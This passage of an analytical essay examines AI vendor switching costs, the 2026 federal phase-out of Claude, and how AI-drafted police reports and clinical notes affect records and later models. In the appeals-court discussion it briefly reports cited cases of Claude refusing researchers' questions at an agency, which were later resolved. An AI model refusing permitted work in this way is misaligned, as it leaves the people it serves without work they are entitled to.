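The two sets of answers are compatible, although Zapier presents them as a contrast between belief and experience. A move can take three weeks and still be harder than expected. If 66% of leaders had tried to move and 89% expected to need four weeks at most, at least 55% must belong to both groups. So at least five in six of those who had tried still thought four weeks would be enough. The survey also combines moves that failed with moves that only took a lot of work, although a failed move is much better evidence of lock-in.

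Some results suggest that customers are fairly free to change vendors. Besides the two-thirds who had tried to move, 44% used several vendors at once to spread their risk. But only 6% could lose their main vendor without any interruption, and 27% relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. If a company uses one vendor's model to write code and another's to answer customers, neither vendor may be ready to take over the other's job.

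IBM, which also sells AI, got more pessimistic answers from 1,000 executives. Rallies reports that 71% found it difficult to switch their main AI vendor, and 81% expected a seven-day outage to cause severe or critical disruption. They had averaged six interruptions in two years, with causes such as price increases and model retirements.

All these figures are about disruption to business. A firm could find a switch disruptive without any loss of safety, or find it easy and not notice that the new model makes more mistakes.

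### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the order included a six-month phase-out. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had rejected them.

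The order is a useful test of switching costs because it applied to everyone. Organizations that switch by choice are likely to be those that find switching easy or have found something better, but these agencies had to leave regardless.

Several civilian agencies switched vendors quickly. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, about 100 Treasury engineers had used Anthropic's products to write code, and a spokesman said the migration to alternatives from OpenAI and Google had "proceeded easily". The State Department had designed its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models. Republic World's *After Pentagon, More Agencies Switch to OpenAI* reports that three days after the order, staff learned from a memo that StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for now. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls that model outdated, so the quick change may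 have given users a weaker tool. NASA had one Claude chatbot in a pilot and another in preparation, and it was unclear whether either had a backup model.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had little to lose by leaving Claude. It had given all its staff access only in December, so they had less than three months to form habits. The contract was no obstacle either, since Anthropic was charging each agency one dollar for a year.

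The Pentagon took longer. Its analysts used Claude through Maven, a platform run by Palantir that organizes intelligence and helps identify targets. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

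The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products on 5 October, just over seven months after the order. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that it had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). A week later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar and Michael both had reason to describe the change as smooth, and the BBC's sources were largely anonymous, so it remains uncertain when Maven stopped using Claude.

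Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but seven months is not a reliable measure of how hard it is to switch, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, which was a bad time to change analysts' tools.

The law was also unsettled. On 28 August, a federal judge found the government's actions unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). Four weeks later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government was still opposing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit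 Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Managers who expected the courts to overturn the ban would have had little reason to comply quickly.

While the Pentagon was replacing the model, it deepened its commitment to the Maven platform. In a letter dated 9 March, the deputy secretary of defense said Maven would become a program of record, a status that brings stable, long-term funding. The News' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that the ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted the complication that Maven itself used Claude.

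Maven fits the theory of self-reinforcement better than Claude does. Each command that adds its data and trains its staff probably makes the platform more useful to the others, whereas an analyst gains little from a colleague using the same language model. Similarly, Aldermere could perhaps replace its alert within months, but almost everything else in the hospital depends on the record system.

Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than both. User preference and speed don't measure how often a model identifies the wrong target or how often an analyst catches the mistake, so safety could have improved or worsened.

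### When the supplier withdraws

Switching costs can keep a customer with a supplier that wants to end the relationship. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI models from several companies, nearly lost access to OpenAI's models. Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow the terms. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided.

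The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without giving a new end date. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build.

We therefore can't tell from the episode how well users would have coped, though most would probably have managed. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that, according to Cursor's chief executive, OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

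As a workaround, the other 5% could connect their own paid OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would not have restored features such as autocomplete and background agents. A team that had built its routines around those features would have had to change how it worked, even though it could still use the same models.

Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its models in June. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the company said it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the US government imposed export controls on them. Ten days later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5. Thorough testing and good staff training would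 not have prevented a customer from losing its model.

If Aldermere's vendor withdrew the alert with 76 days' notice, the hospital could run a replacement silently for a month and still have six weeks to train nurses. With one day's notice, it would have to rely on nurses who still make full rounds, and would only then learn how long its wards can work safely without the alert. A buyer can easily check the notice period before signing, and it may matter more to patients than the price.

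### Lock-in or a durable investment?

The federal agencies do not meet Sydow and colleagues' test for lock-in, because they adopted alternatives, some within days. An outside shock ended their use of Claude, which is consistent with Vergne and Durand's definition of lock-in, but there is no sign that the agencies had wanted to leave earlier but could not.

Most choices of AI vendor look more like ordinary durable investments than lock-in. People keep using what they have bought because replacing it takes work, until they have a strong enough reason to switch. The contrast between the Treasury's engineers and the Pentagon's analysts is consistent with leaving becoming harder as use grows. But the two groups also differed in how secret their work was and how much harm a mistake could do, so the contrast does not establish self-reinforcement. The case for lock-in is stronger for platforms such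 as Maven and hospital record systems, though it would still require showing that a better alternative exists.

Sensitive dependence has the least support, because nobody seems to have shown that a small early difference between vendors led to a large difference in safety. Edelson and colleagues found that vendors' alerts differ in performance, but they compared the alerts on patient stays in one hospital system, so the study could not show how patients fare at hospitals that use one product or the other for years.

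The dispute over Claude began with a difference in vendors' terms, which the appeals court treated as a matter of safety. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited. The judges had to decide only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, a much lower standard than showing that a refusal had harmed someone. Anthropic wanted its restrictions in order to prevent harm from surveillance and autonomous weapons.

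When HHS switched Claude off, it told staff that it would preserve their user history, so it may have the records to compare the vendors directly. It could give the replacement models a sample of the old requests and ask reviewers to count the errors in both sets of answers, without telling them which model wrote which. That would measure the difference between the vendors at the time of the switch. To find out whether the difference grew, HHS would also have to count, a year or two later, how many of the new models' errors its staff were catching.

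## AI outputs in records: can the effects be undone?

HHS could compare its vendors only because it had decided to keep its staff's old requests and answers. Aldermere's managers made no such decision about the AI-written summaries in patients' charts. They turned on automatic filing and did not change the related settings.

Those settings matter once somebody doubts what is in a chart.

| Design choice | What it lets the hospital do later |
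|---|---|
| Label AI text with the program and version | Find everything the program wrote |
| Keep the first draft | See what the AI wrote before anyone changed it |
| Keep the source, such as audio of a consultation | Check the text against what people said |
| Log people's edits | Measure how many errors staff catch |
| Log copying from one note to another | Follow an error to the places it reached |
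| Record which patients' care the AI influenced | Allow for that influence when training a new model |

Aldermere can switch on labels in a minute, at any time, but only new notes will have them. This differs from lock-in, where the choice itself is hard to change. If nobody recorded which sentences in last year's charts came from the AI, Aldermere could recover only part of that information, however much it spent. Staff could guess from the writing style, and the vendor might have some logs.

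### How an error spreads

Suppose Aldermere's software drafts 10,000 notes a month, and 2% of them go into the chart with an error that could affect a patient's treatment. That makes 200 faulty notes a month, or 2,400 a year.

People reuse notes. A physician writing a discharge letter may copy the list of diagnoses from a summary, and the software may draw on the letter when it writes the next summary. If each faulty note leads to 0.5 further faulty notes on average, the first 2,400 lead to 1,200 more, those lead to 600, and so on. The eventual total is

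2,400 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2,400 / (1 − 0.5) = 4,800

If each faulty note leads to an average of r more, the total is 2,400/(1 − r) when r is below 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 1,200 faulty notes, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 12,000. At 1.1, each round of copying is 10% larger than the one before, and the total keeps growing until, for example, staff notice the error or the hospital has no more notes to write about those patients.

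Two hospitals with an r close to 1 could therefore end up with very different charts even if their copying habits differed only slightly. Aldermere could estimate its r by taking 100 known faulty notes and counting the later notes that took the error directly from one of them. If it found 40, r would be about 0.4. It could lower r by having a nurse approve each summary, or by preventing the software from using its own earlier summaries as a source.

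### The cost of a recall

Suppose the vendor tells Aldermere that for one month the program left allergies out of some summaries. The hospital produced 40,000 notes that month, 10,000 of them drafted by the AI, and checking a note takes three minutes. If the AI's drafts are labeled, staff can check them in 500 hours. Otherwise they have to check all 40,000 notes, which would take 2,000 hours, a large amount of work but a feasible one for the hospital.

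Staff also need something to check each note against. They can look up an allergy elsewhere in the chart or ask the patient. But if a note misreports what a patient said during a consultation and nobody kept the audio, staff may not be able to establish the patient's actual words, even with extra hours of checking.

Labels would not be enough to find every error either. With an r of 0.5, that month's 200 faulty notes would eventually lead to 200 more, some of them written by people and therefore without an AI label. Finding those would require a log of copying between notes.

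### Police reports written with Draft One

Police departments in the United States have already encountered this problem. Axon's Draft One generates a draft police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer corrects the draft, fills in the gaps, signs a statement that it is accurate and pastes it into the department's records.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined user manuals and records from departments that used Draft One (EFF, 2025). It found that the product saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once the officer closed the window, the draft disappeared and nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create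 "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Two responses to EFF's records requests suggest that labels make AI-drafted reports easier to find later. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a label at the end of each AI-drafted report, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from a four-month period. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such label and replied that they could not produce a list.

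EFF's conclusion that there was no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One goes too far when applied to the lists. When police in Frederick, Colorado, had the same difficulty as Lafayette, Axon exported a list from its own internal records. Lafayette could perhaps have obtained one too, though it would have needed Axon's help. The conclusion is much stronger for the drafts, because Axon had not kept them.

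Axon replied in a statement to Ars Technica, quoted at length in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025). The company said that every use of Draft One left an entry in a permanent audit trail, that reports included a disclaimer by default, and that departments could now export figures on use. It also argued that police have long kept only the final report, not the edits that led to it. EFF had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that a report typed on a word processor has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of an officer and a company's software. EFF's argument is stronger, because an officer can explain in court why she changed her own wording, but without the draft she may not remember whether a disputed phrase was hers.

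California then made the choice for its police when the governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law requires every page of a report written with AI to name the program and state that AI helped to write it, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). Police must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, according to the California State Senate. An analysis by the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by AI", so a version partly edited by an officer would not qualify. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, went further and refused to accept any narrative that police had produced with AI, as EFF reported in a later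 review.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature for keeping original drafts, which the company scheduled for December 2025 in response to such laws. The feature is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies first. A department with no legal duty to keep drafts could easily never turn it on. The feature saves only the unedited draft, but comparing it with the final report shows what changed. Officers can delete the label text before submitting a report, so a keyword search may miss some reports, although the audit trail still records that Draft One was used.

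Departments can also set Draft One to insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, that officers must remove before submitting the report. This should catch officers who do not read the draft at all, but it cannot show whether officers who do read it would notice a plausible mistake, such as a wrong street name.

### How often clinical notes are wrong

Hospitals have published more about the errors in their AI drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They rated 356 drafts from their own consultations.

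| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Invented something nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Misused or misattributed something from the conversation | 9.3% |
| Any error that risked serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

One of the serious errors was a false statement that the patient had diabetes. About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems.

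At a rate of 5.3%, a hospital with 10,000 drafts a month would have 530 with a dangerous error. To bring that down to the 2% in the Aldermere example, staff would have to correct about 62% of them. At Aldermere nobody has to approve a summary before the software files it, so the hospital may correct far fewer. (Its summaries draw on the chart and not on a conversation, so their error rate could also be quite different.)

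In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures, the Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. An unedited note doesn't prove carelessness, since far more than 14.9% of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them. The variation between physicians is more worrying. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, which is hard to explain by the quality of the drafts alone. Taylor and colleagues counted errors in the drafts, so their figures do not show how many remained in the signed notes.

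Clinicians seem to edit AI-drafted notes mainly for substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* covers 200 consultations, in which the most frequent edits were to orders, such as laboratory tests (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Style edits were much rarer (7.2%). However, studying edits reveals only the errors that people caught.

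Some errors are much easier to catch than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft in which the drug pantoprazole became the Dutch word for plant care, an obvious mistake. Another draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. The cardiologists caught both errors, but the second reads like ordinary medical advice, and reviewers often accept wrong suggestions that look reasonable. The errors that survive review are therefore probably the more believable ones, and the next reader is also likely to accept and copy them.

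Results from Ontario look worse. The province used two simulated consultations to test 20 AI scribes that it had approved for health care providers to buy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Nine invented information and 12 recorded the wrong drug, Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that all 20 had at least one problem, but adds that the results apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 and that the products are changing quickly.

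The Ontario figures count products, whereas the Davis figures count notes. If 11.5% of a product's notes contained invented content, the chance of finding some in at least one of two notes would be about 22%. In Ontario, it was found for 45% of products. The simulated conversations may have been harder than ordinary consultations. The testers may also have noticed more invented content because they could compare each note with a known conversation, while the Davis physicians relied on memory.

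A low error rate per fact can still mean many faulty notes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI scribe got 46 of 2,160 items (2%) wrong in a test on simulated medication histories. It recorded one prawn allergy as no known allergies. If errors were independent, about a third of histories with 20 items would contain at least one error.

Much of this evidence comes from clinicians who audited their own notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on self-audits, and says independent checks are difficult because the underlying models are proprietary. But a hospital can check its notes without seeing inside the model. If it keeps the audio for a few months, with patients' consent, a second clinician can listen to a sample and count the errors in both the draft and the signed note.

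### Training new models on altered records

An AI system can also alter a hospital's records without adding any text. When a nurse acts on its alert and the patient recovers, the chart shows dangerous readings followed by a good outcome. A model trained on many such charts may give the same readings a lower risk score, even though the patients recovered only because someone stepped in.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this effect with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict deaths. To represent a hospital using the model to save lives, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients it had correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered records and set its threshold so that it still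 caught 90% of deaths.

After one retraining, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a 2022 preprint by Vaid and colleagues, reports that when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after the first retraining, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 for every 100 survivors. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48.

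The losses from this feedback levelled off after two or three rounds, but they were surprisingly large even when few outcomes changed. Average specificity was 0.48 when 5% of the correct warnings prevented a death and 0.41 when half did. This may be partly because the simulation also counted as dead 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, as if staff had neglected them. A model needs a lower threshold to catch 90% of deaths when some of the patients who died had looked healthy, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining damages the model even without neglect.

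The order in which a hospital introduces its models could matter too. In another scenario, the simulated hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury, and then built one to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training records, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If the kidney model's warnings were effective half the time, the simulation changed 185 of those deaths to survivals. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity compared with one trained on unaltered records. A hospital that built the mortality model first would have avoided this loss, but using that model might then have altered the records for training the kidney model. Vaid and colleagues simulated only one order, so their results don't show which is better.

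The preprint also simulates using both models at once. Treating a patient based on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which can invalidate the other model's prediction. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 259 predictions became invalid, and when they acted on 75%, 12,803 did. The preprint calls this increase exponential, but it is also close to quadratic, since acting on 7.5 times as many warnings invalidated about 49 times as many predictions (7.5² is about 56). Either way, the number of invalid predictions grows with how much staff use the models, not with time, so this is not sensitive dependence in the strict sense.

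Vaid and colleagues tried giving the new model data on which patients' care had followed a prediction, and they also tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Both remedies helped, but neither fully restored performance, and both require a record of which predictions staff acted on. Without that record, a hospital would have to exclude every patient the old model had flagged, which would remove many of the sickest patients from its data.

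Evidence from real hospitals is somewhat reassuring. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, Epic's second sepsis model did better than the first, even though the hospitals that tuned it had already been using sepsis alerts. But the second model had a different and probably better design, so it might have done even better with unaltered records. The first model may also have changed too few outcomes to do much damage to the records.

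### Which effects are permanent

The table gives a judgement on each effect.

| Effect | Can the hospital undo it? | Could managers have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list the AI-written notes | Usually, from the vendor's logs or by checking every note | Yes |
| The drafts, audio or edits are gone | No | Yes |
| An error has spread to other notes | Mostly, if staff can trace the copies and check the facts | Yes, but not how far it would spread |
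| Care prompted by AI has altered the training data | Partly, if someone recorded which predictions staff acted on | In outline, because researchers had already described such feedback |

Correcting a chart also does nothing for a patient who has already received the wrong drug because of it.

Among Aldermere's four choices, lost information is the clearest case of a small early decision with a permanent effect, and it requires neither chaos nor self-reinforcement. If the twin hospital had labelled its summaries and Aldermere had not, the two would have looked equally safe until the vendor announced a fault. The twin would then have found its affected patients much sooner. Unlike lock-in, the effect is limited because no more information is lost once Aldermere changes the setting. Many old errors also stop mattering, because a new blood test can show that a patient does not have diabetes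 even if an old note lists it.

A hospital that keeps everything has to protect recordings of consultations, which contain things patients would not want strangers to hear, and may have to hand them over in a lawsuit. Labels raise few of these concerns and cost very little, so there seems to be little reason to leave them off. Aldermere could reasonably begin by keeping drafts and audio for a year, because it can delete them later if nobody has needed them.
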